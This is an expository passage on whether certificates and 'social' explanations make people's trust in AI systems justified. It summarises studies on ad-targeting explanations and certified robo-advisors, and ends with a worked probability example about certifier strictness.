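The experiments show that raw results are a poor substitute for a summary. A small on-screen table showing that 70 per cent of treated patients recovered under either label would have given the physicians the comparison they failed to make.

### Certificates

Many users will never read a system's error rate, but a certificate lets them rely on someone who has. Most people board a plane without knowing how it works because they trust the authorities that oversee airlines. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues extend this idea to AI in *Social Explainability of AI* (2022), where they distinguish technical explanations of how a system works from "social" explanations, which describe the institutions and rules around it.

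In one study, 350 people in Britain saw online adverts that an AI had supposedly picked for them. Some participants read a technical explanation, which listed how much weight the AI gave to features such as search history. Others read that the Information Commissioner's Office had certified the AI, that the company would store their data for only 24 hours, or that it would not pass their data on. Some of these statements came with a brief technical reason, such as an earlier search for carpentry tools.

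Technical explanations produced the lowest trust among people who rated their digital skills lowest, and the highest among those who rated their skills highest. Social statements with a technical reason earned more trust than social statements alone. But Kroeger and colleagues measured trust by asking whether people felt confident in the system and liked using it for decisions. The adverts were not really tailored to the participants, so they couldn't judge whether the system worked. The researchers accept that winning trust doesn't show that a system deserves it. Even a true promise about data protection isn't evidence that the adverts are well chosen or that a biopsy model is accurate.

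Certificates don't reliably raise trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group had a program with no assurance of quality. Another read that TÜV, an inspection agency best known for checking cars, had certified the program. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the program worked correctly, and the rest had a certified human adviser.

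| | No assurance | Certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Felt knowledge of the program (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three programs, although people who read about the proof felt they knew more about the program than people who had no assurance. By contrast, people's decisions in the income study improved without any change in how well they felt they understood the AI.

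Participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year, and this changed their trust substantially. They may have given this result too much weight, since one investment can do well or badly because of the market. Their indifference to the certificate is easier to defend, because its description included a statement that it did not ensure that the program worked correctly.

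Other studies of labels have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews some that found higher trust and some that found no effect, and mentions a theory that labels work best for systems people already consider moderately trustworthy. People also misread labels. Tausch and colleagues cite research on an early seal for online shops. The seal certified the shops' business and security practices, but it led customers to expect better products.

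Whether a certificate justifies trust depends on how often bad systems get one. Suppose half of the biopsy models on the market are good enough, and a certifier approves 90 per cent of these. If it also approves 10 per cent of the bad ones, the chance that a certified model is good is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.90.$$

If a certifier approves 60 per cent of the bad models, the chance falls to 0.60, although the certificate looks the same. A clinician can't tell the two certifiers apart unless they publish what they test and how many models fail. She also needs to know which patients the tests covered. A strict certifier that looked only at overall accuracy would approve a model that was right for 90 per cent of patients but only 60 per cent of those with emphysema, and she wouldn't know about the lower figure.
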